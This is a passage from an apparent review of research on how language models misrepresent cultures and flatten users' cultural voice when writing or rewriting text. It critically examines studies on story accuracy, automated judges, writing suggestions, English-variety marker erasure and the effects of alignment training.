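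The result probably overstates what the models knew. Multiple-choice and true-or-false questions made up 43% of the English set, and a model can get some of those right by guessing. A question about the statue also directs the model to the statue, whereas a story has hundreds of details and no indication of which ones matter. In Indian languages, the models got four in ten answers wrong, so ignorance could explain many of their errors. The weakest model in those languages, Aya 32B, which the AI company Cohere designed to be multilingual and multicultural, correctly answered 36.5% of the questions from its own stories.

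Developers cannot rely on a quiz about Indian customs to show that a model's stories about India are accurate. A model may pass the quiz and still write a story that gets customs wrong, for example by having chicken served outside the Golden Temple.

### African communities and automated judges

Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, worked with 19 people from five African communities: Hausa in Nigeria, Kikuyu and Luo in Kenya, AmaXhosa in South Africa and Xichangana in Mozambique. They read 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with type 2 diabetes, which seven models had written in English or, for Mozambique, Portuguese. They highlighted words and parts of images that did or did not fit their culture, and scored each story from 0 to 100. They then discussed their judgements in 15 sessions of about two hours each.

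Members judged that 86% of the text and 74% of the image parts they highlighted fit the culture. A story could fail even when most of its details were correct. One story used a Kikuyu name in a setting that otherwise belonged to other cultures, and the name seemed "thrown in".

The discussions revealed eight kinds of fault, several of which overlap with the Indian categories. One of the new ones is substitution, in which a neighbouring culture replaces the right one. Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa readers all found sadza, a Zimbabwean food, in stories supposedly about them. Readers in Mozambique noticed fluent Portuguese with some Brazilian grammar. An American bias can't explain either error, since the replacements came from elsewhere in Africa or from Brazil.

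The readers also noticed omissions in stories that contained no mistakes. An AmaXhosa reader described one as "a story anybody from any culture could narrate". An evaluator who only counted errors would miss this fault, because recognising it requires knowing what else the story could have included.

Members do not always agree, which matters when a study has about four of them per community. Ochieng and colleagues measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, where 1 means that the readers gave identical scores. The correlation was 0.81 for the Hausa readers, about 0.6 for the Luo, AmaXhosa and Kikuyu readers, and 0.33 for the Xichangana readers. The Xichangana readers disagreed less than 0.33 suggests. They thought nearly all the stories were poor, with an average score of 24.5, and disagreed mainly about how poor.

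Evaluation by members is slow, so developers are tempted to use models to score stories instead. Ochieng and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-5.5, the same scoring guide. For the Luo stories, the models' scores correlated closely with the readers' scores (0.82 to 0.89). For the AmaXhosa stories, no model's scores had a statistically reliable relationship with the readers'. For the Xichangana stories, the models scored 35 to 45 points too high. A developer who relied on those scores, which were in the sixties, might have released stories that the community considered a failure.

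The judge models' scores alone would not have shown which communities the models had misjudged. That requires asking members of each community about at least a sample of their stories. GPT-5.5 scored the Kikuyu stories too low, so a single correction for all five communities would have made some of the scores worse.

Scores also leave out how a portrayal makes people feel. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), people evaluated AI-generated images of their own cultures by answering separate questions about credibility, about stereotypes or demeaning connotations, and about satisfaction and emotional response. The same questions would work for text. The answers would also provide some of the evidence that Chien and Danks want, because they would record an effect on the reader and not just a feature of the output.

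### What residents name and what models describe

For *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, Van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026) at Google surveyed 5,629 adults in 13 countries between September 2024 and January 2025. They started by asking people what matters in their culture, rather than by having them react to a story a model had already written. One question asked respondents to name, in their own words, the "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" they considered most important.

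In *Cultural Authenticity*, Van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) used the answers from nine of the countries as a standard for judging models. A Gemini model labeled each answer by facet, such as architecture, cuisine or customs, and each country's profile is the share of labels that went to each facet. On average, 45% of labels went to architecture and physical spaces, 14% to customs and 7% to cuisine. Values, norms, beliefs and morality together received 6.7%, ranging from 2% in Mexico to nearly 12% in Brazil.

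The researchers then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku 85 prompts about each country, running each prompt five times. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify which facets each of the 425 responses mentioned, and converted the counts into shares. GPT-4o and Claude matched residents' priorities less well in countries culturally further from the United States, while Gemini showed no such trend. Gemini also came closest to residents' priorities in six of the nine countries. This ranking needs independent confirmation because Google makes Gemini and ran the study, and Gemini models did the coding.

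The comparison is complicated by the different formats of the answers. A person filling in a survey might write only "Berlin wall", while a model asked to tell everything it knows about Germany writes several paragraphs that touch on almost every facet. If every response mentioned all 11 facets, each would receive about 9% of the mentions. Architecture's share would then be 36 points below the residents' average, even if most of the model's text were about famous buildings. Values would receive a larger share than residents gave them in six of the nine countries.

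This casts doubt on the conclusion that the models neglect people's value-based priorities. *Cultural Authenticity* also describes the models as overweighting every facet equally, which is impossible for shares that add up to 100%. It suggests that the models may have a "tourist gaze", the sociologist John Urry's term for an outsider's attention to the exotic and easily consumed. But residents themselves named the Colosseum, Borobudur and the Berlin Wall, and a description that covered little except monuments would score fairly well on this measure.

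### Whether the models share the same errors

*Cultural Authenticity* claims that all three models make the same mistakes. For each model, the researchers subtracted the residents' share for every facet in every country from the model's share. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.968, 0.971 and 0.977. The researchers conclude that the models share a systemic bias from their training, and that switching from one to another would hardly help.

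The subtraction can produce such a correlation by itself, because each model's error contains the same human profile. Suppose there are only three facets:

| | Architecture | Customs | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Model A | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Error of A | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Error of B | −0.30 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The two models' errors correlate at 0.98, slightly higher than in the study, but their own profiles correlate at −0.76. Model A mentions customs least and Model B mentions them most, so they describe the society in nearly opposite ways. Their errors still correlate because both models' profiles are fairly flat and the residents' profile is steep.

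The algebra shows why. If A and B are the models' profiles and H is the residents' profile, the covariance of the errors is

cov(A − H, B − H) = cov(A, B) − cov(A, H) − cov(B, H) + var(H).

Only the first term measures whether the two models resemble each other. The last term, the variance of the residents' profile, is always positive and is the same for any pair of models. In the example, it makes up 94% of the total. It could also dominate in the real data, because residents gave architecture much more than anything else. In the average profile for the nine countries, architecture alone accounts for over four-fifths of the variance.

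The correlation of 0.97 shows that the three models differ from the residents' profile in similar ways, mostly by giving landmarks too small a share, so someone who wanted more landmarks would gain little by switching models. It does not show that the models describe countries alike, or that a common bias in their training data causes the gap between models and residents. The researchers could test whether the models' descriptions are similar by correlating their profiles directly, which requires no new data. They could also ask residents for several paragraphs, or models for one line, to see how much of the gap disappears when the formats match.

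The three models may still be alike. Models from different companies gave similar answers to value surveys, and many learned from much the same web pages.

### Values in what members object to

Most of these studies concern the visible side of a culture. Qadri and colleagues counted references to museums and trade, and the profiles in *Cultural Authenticity* mainly describe buildings and customs. Complaints about the Indian and African stories were often about food, places, clothes and language. Such mistakes can annoy people without involving their core values.

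Some customs, however, express a value. One reader objected to meat being sold beside the Golden Temple because it would offend visitors' religious feelings. A Xichangana reader objected to a patient wearing a hat in a hospital because people in Mozambique consider it disrespectful. In both cases, a small detail in the model's output broke a rule about respect.

Some of Bhagat and colleagues' story prompts came closer to testing values. One asked for a story about a young person torn between a traditional value and a personal desire, and what that person learns from the choice. Another set the elders' traditional approach to a problem against a modern, logical one. These are good tests of whether a model overrides a value, because a model could have the young person choose personal desire every time. But none of the seven categories covers how the conflict ends, so stories with accurate food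 and kinship terms could have the same individualist moral in every town without being flagged.

The prompts also assume that tradition conflicts with personal desire or logic. One annotator questioned a similar assumption in a story about parents who had put their daughter's education and career ahead of traditional customs, saying that pursuing an education has nothing to do with neglecting one's roots. The annotator was objecting to how the story set education against tradition, an objection that is hard to express as an error in any single fact.

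In the global survey, how important a value appeared depended heavily on the question. When van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues asked about artifacts and practices, people named landmarks. When they asked the same people to choose the three social identities most important to their culture from a list of 19, 48% chose "religion or tradition", 39% family and 36% nationality. "Religion or tradition" was among the top three in every country. That option combines two things a secular traditionalist would separate, but the contrast with the landmarks is still large. A developer who took the landmarks as a full account of what people care about would miss religion almost completely.

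The survey also suggests that omission is not always a harm. The share of respondents who said that some aspects of their culture should never appear in generative AI tools ranged from 23% in Mexico to 42% in the United Arab Emirates, and was 43% in a very small sample in Cameroon. Respondents across the countries named religious objects, sacred practices and sacred texts, and one Nigerian respondent wrote "prayers". A Brazilian respondent objected to samba and Carnival appearing commercially and out of context. If a model left out a prayer, some members would see this as erasure and others as respect. People who wanted something left out were a minority in every country, so a developer who followed the majority would override the wishes of many believers.

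The researchers recruited the survey's respondents online, which favours people comfortable with technology. All the Nigerian respondents were under 35, and more than half of the Americans were under 25. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's population, but this could not make up for the absence of older Nigerians.

Unlike these studies, Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) surveyed people about their own conversations with chatbots. It covered 81 people from more than 22 countries. Cohere sells language models and promotes its work on languages other than English, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Cohere recruited volunteers through social media and research communities. About half worked in technology or engineering, and 85% used AI at least daily.

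Of these respondents, 63% reported that an AI system had violated their cultural norms at least once, and 38% rated AI's understanding of their culture below 5 out of 10. People who use a chatbot every day have many chances to encounter at least one violation. Cohere also reports that 67% feared AI would marginalise their culture or reduce it to stereotypes, but this includes everyone who chose the midpoint or higher on a five-point scale. None of these percentages can be taken to represent users in general, because the respondents were volunteers.

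The respondents' own examples are more useful. Some concern local knowledge, such as a question in a Croatian dialect about whether a tram was running, and others concern manners, such as a German respondent's complaint that AI gets formality wrong. The examples closest to an overridden value came from people using Egyptian Arabic, Hindi, Korean and several other languages, who said AI often gave them Western accounts of historical events and overlooked their own society's perspective. Cohere did not publish the conversations or ask which models people had used, so nobody can check what the answers left out or whether the respondents had asked for a particular point of view.

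## Experiments on models that rewrite people's own words

Unlike Cohere's survey, writing experiments produce texts that researchers can check. The user supplies the words and the values they express, and asks the model only for help. Researchers can compare the text before and after, as they could with GPT-3's altered summaries, or compare people who wrote with a model to people who wrote without one. The results also bear more directly on harm than survey answers do, because if a model removes an apology from an email to the user's boss, the boss doesn't see it.

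### Suggestions that appear while people write

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each person wrote at least 50 words in English on a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival, plus an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The tasks follow Hofstede's model of culture as an onion, with symbols, heroes and rituals in the outer layers and values at the core. The email was meant to elicit values. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans saw grey suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with a keystroke. The others wrote without suggestions.

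Accepted suggestions made up 53% of the Indian writers' text on average, compared with 42% for the Americans. The suggestions also made the two groups' essays more alike. The average cosine similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider between small and medium. A program trained to tell Indian from American essays classified 90.6% correctly without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the leave emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, not much better than the 55% that would result from labeling every email "Indian".

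Correcting grammar does not seem to explain the convergence, because the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups. However, two people who accept text from the same model will write more alike regardless of where the model's habits come from. To see which group's writing had shifted towards the other's, Agarwal and colleagues compared each group's assisted essays with the other group's unassisted ones. Suggestions moved Indian essays towards unassisted American writing by 0.22 standard deviations and American essays towards unassisted Indian writing by 0.12. This suggests that the model pulls writing towards Western styles, but Indian essays also contained more of the model's text, which could explain at least part of the difference.

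Indians modified a suggestion in 63.5% of tasks and Americans in 59.4%, but this gap could easily be due to chance, because the percentages varied so much across 100 random resamplings of the data. The paper calls the difference large and significant, but its test treated the 100 resamplings as 100 new observations.

Most writers kept their own subjects despite the model's suggestions. The model's first festival suggestion was always Christmas, but only 5 of the 36 Indians who saw suggestions wrote about it, compared with 3 of the 24 who saw none. Its first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi. Three Indians who saw suggestions chose sushi, and none of those who wrote without suggestions did. The share who wrote about an Indian public figure was 44% with suggestions and 54% without, a difference too small to be very meaningful in groups of this size.

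The clearest apparent loss of a value is in the descriptions of Diwali. One person writing without the model described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, and worshipping cows. Another, writing with the model's suggestions, described lights, sweets, new clothes, gifts and "a time filled with happiness and warmth". Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as reducing a religious festival to a generic celebration. But different people wrote the two essays, and the second writer may have been less devout. The study compared groups, so it cannot show what any one writer would have said without the model.

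Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) ran a follow-up with 149 people, *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, and again found that Indians relied more on the suggestions. Most of the suggestions were neutral towards the values in GPT-4o's answers to 15 World Values Survey questions, so autocomplete seems to have spread stock phrases more than opinions. A neutral phrase can still do harm if a writer accepts it instead of mentioning the goddess.

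### Whole drafts of emails to a superior

Email programs now offer complete drafts. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) tested their effect on 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time workers in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*. Each participant wrote three emails to a supervisor in their own language: one asking a favour, one disagreeing and one refusing a task. They wrote the first without help. For the other two, they could request an AI draft, edit it freely and submit it.

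One draft was direct and the other indirect. The anthropologist Edward Hall called these styles low-context and high-context, because indirect speakers leave much of the meaning to what both sides already know. Sakai and colleagues counted hedges, apologies, polite request forms and similar markers per 100 words. Without help, the Japanese used significantly more of them than the Americans. The drafts then changed both groups' emails:

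| Writers | Draft | Change in markers per 100 words | Share of final email taken from the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Indirect | +0.23 | 90% |
| Japanese | Direct | −3.70 | 87% |
| American | Indirect | +4.90 | 94% |
| American | Direct | −0.53 | 95% |

The paper concludes that drafts are more disruptive when they clash with the writer's culture. This follows almost automatically from how much text people kept. If a writer keeps a share *r* of a draft with *d* markers per 100 words, and normally uses *b* markers, the change is roughly

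r × (d − b).

Suppose the direct draft has 5 markers, a Japanese writer normally uses 9 and an American 6, and both keep 90% of the draft. The Japanese writer's email then has 3.6 fewer markers than usual and the American's has 0.9 fewer, although both treated the draft the same way. In the experiment, the Japanese writers kept slightly less of the direct draft than of the indirect one.

Personal differences in politeness almost disappeared when people wrote with a draft. Among writers of the same nationality with the same type of draft, someone who used one more politeness marker per 100 words when writing alone used only about 0.07 more with a draft. Some of this levelling would have happened anyway, because each email dealt with a different situation.

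Ordinary drafts would probably cause smaller shifts, because the researchers chose the pairs that contrasted most from 54 drafts generated with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Drafts requested in Japanese averaged 10.5 markers per 100 words, compared with 7.8 for those requested in English, so a worker who asks in Japanese is likely to get a draft closer to Japanese custom. Gemini wrote the direct draft for the favour from an English prompt, and the researchers had it translated for the Japanese participants.

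The analysis also covers only people who called up both drafts. That was 97% of the Japanese but 64% of the Americans, partly because some Americans wanted to use their own words. Participants didn't send the emails, so they didn't risk offending a real boss.

The experiment shows that the effect can go either way. An American who accepts an indirect draft sends an email full of apologies that few American managers would expect. A model trained to suit Japanese offices would impose its style on Americans as easily as one trained to suit American offices would impose its style on Japanese workers.

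### Edits to finished essays and stories

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it is safer for people to write the whole text themselves and ask a model only for corrections. The study used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each essay, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, so they could compare each model's revision with the student's.

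The students changed relatively few words, and their revisions shifted the essays' meaning slightly, in many different directions. The models made much larger changes, mostly in the same direction, and their versions sounded less like someone speaking from experience. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used many more adjectives, while the students changed the share of each part of speech by less than 5%.

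Some edits altered the argument. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to revise the essay for grammar, changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", reversing the student's reason. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, but added that this would hold only until the cars could be introduced efficiently. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the models generally made essays more supportive of the technology. They give examples but don't report how many essays changed position.

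The claim that even minimal edits cause large shifts needs qualifying. The prompt for the "minimal" condition told the model to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which is a request for a new version. The grammar prompt was closer to a real request for corrections, but in the main comparison the model also received the expert's comments, many of which asked for changes of substance. On one of the paper's maps of meaning, the average shift from grammar edits with these comments was 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini, compared with only 0.010 to 0.013 without them. A user who asks only for grammar corrections should usually get the same argument back, although a small average could hide an occasional reversal.

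In another experiment from the same paper, 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The researchers gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini. Essays by the 27 who used it heavily were neutral 69% more often than essays by people without access. If 30% of the unassisted essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. But the heavy users chose how much to use the model, and people with no strong opinion may be more willing to let a model write for them. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not would have kept the benefit of random assignment.

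Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, found similar changes of style in newer models but concluded that the rewriting mostly affected form rather than meaning. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 personal stories. All three used fewer contractions and first-person pronouns, longer words and a more varied vocabulary, whether the prompt asked them to "improve" the story or just to "rewrite" it. Asking them to preserve the author's voice made the changes 32% smaller. Van Nuenen based the conclusion about meaning on the average similarity in meaning between original and rewrite, which was 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model.

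Both papers compared texts using versions of MiniLM, a program that turns text into lists of numbers. Abdulhai and colleagues judged the models' changes large because students had changed their essays less. Van Nuenen judged them small because unrelated texts had a similarity of only 0.22. Both comparisons are reasonable, but neither can show whether a value survived. Swapping "perks" and "cons" leaves nearly all of a sentence's words in place, so the two versions could score as very similar. The rewritten stories also contained fewer words such as "because", and a reader may need the stated reason to see which value led someone to act.

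Rewriting can also hide where a writer comes from. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) found that a model could identify writers' first language from their English essays 88.9% of the time, but only 28.7% after heavy paraphrasing. Correcting only the grammar left many of the clues. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), after models rewrote academic abstracts, a classifier recognised far fewer of the British ones as British and more of the American ones as American. The models may have made the writing more American, or the classifier may have defaulted to "American" when the text contained few clues.

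### Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English

In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) studied "cultural ghosting", in which a model rewrites a text and keeps its message but removes the markers that tie it to a variety of English. They listed 108 such markers from Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English and found 624 instances of them in a collection of emails, social media posts and news articles. Five models then rewrote the texts under three prompts. The first asked for a more professional and grammatical version, the second for clarity and grammar, and the third for clarity and grammar while preserving cultural voice.

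Their identity erasure rate for a text is

(markers in the original − markers in the output) / markers in the original.

An Indian email might say "Kindly do the needful & revert back", which contains three markers. If the model keeps only "revert back", the rate is (3 − 1) / 3, or 0.67. The rate ranges from 0, when every marker survives, to 1, when none do.

With the "professional" prompt, the losses differed by type of marker:

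| Type of marker | Typical change | Instances | Erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness and social position | "Respected sir" becomes "Hello" | 198 | 71.5% |
| Grammar | "Discuss about" becomes "discuss" | 166 | 56.3% |
| Vocabulary | "Do the needful" becomes "take necessary action" | 260 | 37.1% |

Navneet and colleagues had predicted this order. "Respected sir" conveys the relationship between writer and reader, but the request is the same without it, so a model can drop the greeting and still preserve the information in the message. The prompt probably contributed too, because forms of address are among the first things an editor changes to make an email sound professional by American standards, and most have an obvious replacement.

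The paper's main figure is an average erasure rate of about 10%, but by its own count the models erased 53% of marker instances. The 53% is the better measure of how often a marker is erased, because the average probably includes texts that had no markers to erase. The collection had 1,490 texts, including 539 American ones for comparison, but only 624 markers, so most texts contained none. By the paper's own formula, the rate for such a text is undefined and should be left out. But the reported averages use all 1,490 texts per model, so texts without markers apparently counted as zero. If about 325 texts contained all the markers and lost 53% of them, the average over the whole collection would be 11.6%, which is the figure the paper reports for the "professional" prompt.

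Prompting the models to preserve cultural voice lowered the average erasure rate by 29%. If the reduction was the same for texts that contain markers, the models would still have erased more than a third of those markers.

The five models are small and open, with seven or eight billion parameters each, so the results may not hold for the much larger models behind popular chatbots. Differences between the five are also hard to interpret. Qwen3-8B had the lowest average erasure rate, 3.5%, but its rewrites were also the least similar in meaning to the originals. A low erasure rate therefore doesn't show that a model serves writers well, since it can keep a word like "kindly" and still change the message.

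No speakers of the three varieties judged the results. This matters most for what the paper calls false preservation, in which the model keeps "kindly" but the word supposedly loses its sense of rank and becomes ordinary politeness. In the paper's example, the words are the same before and after the rewrite, so only a reader who knows the variety could tell whether anything had changed.

The style that replaces these markers may not be purely Western. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) quotes an AI researcher who wonders whether ChatGPT's elaborate politeness in emails came from the Nigerian annotators who helped train it. If this guess is right, models may spread one Nigerian habit of politeness while removing others.

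### When a lost style is a lost value

The erasure rate counts every missing marker as a loss of cultural voice, but some markers matter much more than others. A form of address carries a value if the recipient would see its omission as a breach of that value. An Indian headmaster who expects "Respected sir" from a parent may find "Hello" disrespectful, but might not notice if "kindly" became "please", since both are polite. Changing "revert back" to "respond" alters the writer's vocabulary but not their relationship with the reader.

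The right level of formality also depends on the language and the occasion. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), a study of English emails translated into Japanese, describes honorifics and awareness of rank as essential when writing to a superior. Japanese builds honorifics into its verbs, so a writer can hardly avoid showing how they see the reader's rank, and a boss would read plain forms as deliberate. Honorifics could seem cold between close friends, but a program that only counted them would score them the same as in an email to a boss.

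A polite response can still break a group's etiquette. In Persian, taarof is an etiquette of ritual offers and refusals, in which a guest may have to decline something several times before accepting, so an immediate "yes, thank you" can be wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which leading models fell more than 40% short of native speakers in situations that called for taarof, because they defaulted to Western directness.

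The content of a message can also express a value. In the email experiment, both drafts asking for leave to attend a friend's wedding acknowledged the supervisor's policy on late requests. In the direct draft, the employee then said that missing the wedding was "truly not an option for me", while in the indirect one the employee asked for permission and called the request selfish. Even without the apologies and honorifics, only the indirect draft would leave the decision to the supervisor. A Japanese employee who submits the direct draft therefore shows less deference to authority as well as less politeness.

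A suggestion can also remove a value while leaving every cultural marker in place. Suppose an Indian employee asks for leave to care for a parent, and a suggestion changes the reason to "personal reasons". The email could keep "Respected sir" and "kindly" and have an erasure rate of 0, yet no longer mention the duty to family that prompted it. Agarwal and colleagues could have looked for such changes, since they designed their email task to bring out values and asked people to explain why they needed to be away. But they analysed the emails only with statistical measures, whereas they read the essays on food, festivals and public figures and coded them for cultural content.

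Some people value their variety of English for its own sake. Navneet and colleagues cite the Nigerian novelist Chinua Achebe, who argued that new Englishes were needed to carry new experiences. A writer who shares this view loses something whenever a model standardises a sentence, even if no reader is offended. Others use a model because they want to sound standard in a job application, and a model that kept "do the needful" would override their request. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Answering in the User's Variety* that speakers should decide whether a chatbot replies in their variety. The same principle fits rewriting, since the original words are the speaker's own.

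Individual choices can still add up to a loss that nobody chose. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, a mathematical study, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) represent an author's style as a mixture of features. If *r* is the style the author prefers, *q* is the model's style and λ is the pressure to conform, from 0 to 1, the author's style eventually settles at

(1 − λ)r + λq.

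As λ rises, everyone's style moves closer to *q*, and when λ reaches 1, all differences disappear. Some convergence is useful because shared conventions make writing clearer. But authors may conform more than is good for everyone if they ignore what others gain from variety. The model covers only style, and its simulations use invented data.

To find out whether a rewrite has removed respect for rank, researchers would have to ask the people who receive it. They could show Japanese managers the emails from the experiment, without saying which writers had used a draft, and ask how respectful each email was. None of these studies did anything like this. Asking writers whether they are satisfied is not enough. Compared with people who wrote without a model, heavy users in the money essay experiment described their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about equally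 satisfied with them.

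## Experiments on training and on attempts to correct the mismatch

The writing experiments tested finished models. Researchers give a base model and its aligned version the same test to find out which behaviors come from alignment training. This works only when a developer has released both versions, so most of the evidence comes from open models, many far smaller than the ones behind popular chatbots.

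It is also hard to compare base models fairly with aligned ones. A base model continues text and is bad at answering questions, so researchers often reword a question as an unfinished sentence. A model that fails nearly every item, or spreads its choices almost evenly over the options, will seem to treat all groups alike. Some of the bias that appears after alignment training may therefore be visible only because the model can now do the task.

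### Dialects, languages and opinions

An early study, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), compared two small base models from 2023, Llama 2 and Mistral, with four chat models built on them (Llama 2 Chat, Tülu, Starling and Zephyr). It also tested the intermediate versions that developers had released.

The dialect test used transcripts of a word-guessing game played by American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English. One player gave hints about a secret word without using certain forbidden words. The model read each conversation up to the point where the other player guessed correctly, and had to supply the word. The base models got 5% to 8% right. After instruction tuning, one version of Mistral improved by 36.3 percentage points on the American games, 27.9 on the Nigerian ones and 20.3 on the Indian ones. Across the models, the gap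 between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1.

Instruction tuning still improved the models' performance for Indian and Nigerian speakers, but it helped Americans most. The gap was tiny at first largely because the base models could hardly play the game, and when a model is right only 5% of the time, its accuracy can't differ much between groups.

The results for other languages were mostly good, even though the developers had meant to build English-speaking assistants. On a reading comprehension test, scores rose in most of nine languages and never fell significantly. Tülu improved in all nine, including Swahili and Telugu. On a second test, which required copying the answer from a paragraph, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six.

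Ryan and colleagues traced the difference to the instruction-tuning data. About 13% of Tülu's examples were in languages other than English, compared with 0.1% of Zephyr's. Bengali was the exception to Tülu's success on the second test. All four chat models did worse in Bengali than their base models. Tülu's data contained 71 Bengali examples out of about 1.3 million, and Zephyr's contained none. A small amount of text in a language can evidently help a lot, but Rystrøm and colleagues found that better language skills do not reliably bring a model closer to local opinion.

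For opinions, the researchers used 245 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in seven countries had answered. Base Llama 2 was 0.3 points closer to American opinion than to Jordanian opinion, and Llama 2 Chat was 4.5 points closer. The corresponding gap for China grew from 1.4 points to 3.1. Base Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, but Llama 2 Chat was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. The gaps for Germany, Australia and Brazil did not clearly change.

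All the models made this switch from Nigeria to the United States. However, a base model that spreads its answers almost evenly will resemble whichever country is most divided, so its closeness to Nigeria may have had little to do with Nigerian values. The shifts are also only a few points, and changing the question format can have a larger effect.

### The countries a model picks as examples

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested whether models choose the United States when they need an example, as they would be expected to if alignment training simply made them more American. The study used 1,320 questions about culture, each asked in 24 languages, for 31,680 prompts. A typical prompt asked what values shape family life in an unspecified place, and told the model to be brief and choose the place itself.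 Another model then identified the countries in each answer.

The eight models mostly chose a country where the language of the question is official, from 43% of prompts for Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. Among other countries, Japan came first for five models and the United States for two, and the two tied for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The word "obsessed" in the title fits some languages better than others. Japan received about 13,300 mentions in some 253,000 answers (roughly 5%) across all 24 languages, but 2,893 mentions in 10,560 answers (about 27%) in English.

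In languages with little text online, the models' answers covered a narrower range of countries, usually in or near the place where the language is spoken. A question in Assamese is therefore likely to get an answer about India, while one in English may well get an answer about Japan.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight open base models with their instruction-tuned versions to find out when the preference appears, using English prompts reworded as sentences to complete. Six of the eight named more countries after tuning. But Japan and the United States took a larger share of the mentions, and most other countries' shares fell. The researchers measured the spread with an entropy score, which is 0 when every answer names the same country and 1 when the mentions are perfectly even. The score fell for seven of the eight pairs and rose slightly for Gemma 2 9B, although the researchers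 write in the paper that it fell for all eight.

They then tested OLMo, a family of models whose developers also release the intermediate stages:

| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The largest change came with instruction tuning in every case. The paper describes the later stages as only marginally reversing this change, but the largest model regained half of what it had lost. The base models' even spread across countries is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks, since a model that completes sentences haphazardly will also name countries haphazardly.

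Models can favor Japan as an example without expressing Japanese values. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) found that when the prompt did not specify a culture, Gemma 2 9B's answers most often resembled the United States (33.1%) or the United Kingdom (26.9%). A model may therefore describe Japan when asked about culture but still default to Anglo-American life in answers to other questions.

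### How preference tuning treats a divided group of raters

Preference tuning can nearly remove an answer that a large minority of raters prefer, and the reward model's scores don't show why the raters disagreed. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer X and 20% prefer answer Y. The reward model gives each answer one score, regardless of who is asking, so to predict the raters' choices it has to score X higher than Y by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. It would learn the same difference whether the raters were two groups that firmly disagreed or all mildly preferred X and chose it four times out of five, because the formula contains nothing about the rater.

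The idealised model then gives X to nearly everyone, including users who agree with the 20%, unless the penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour is strong. If the raters are unrepresentative, the model can favour X even when most users would have preferred Y.

Real preference tuning often has much weaker effects. Ryan and colleagues gave the reward model used to train Starling 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, with 181 countries filled in as answers. On average, it ranked the United States above every other country except Morocco. For a smaller set of countries covered by a 2017 Gallup poll, its ranking correlated at 0.93 with Americans' opinions. But Starling itself did not pick up this ranking, and its preferences stayed close to those of base Mistral. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions of this kind did not come up during preference tuning,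 so the reward model's scores could not change Starling's answers to them.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and saved copies during training. The copies answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Instruction tuning changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the examples. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between people and a chatbot, raised its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, and that probability had essentially peaked after 9% of the training steps. Training it on Alpaca, a dataset of artificial tasks, hardly affected neutrality but raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15. These shifts matched the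 stances in the datasets, where 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

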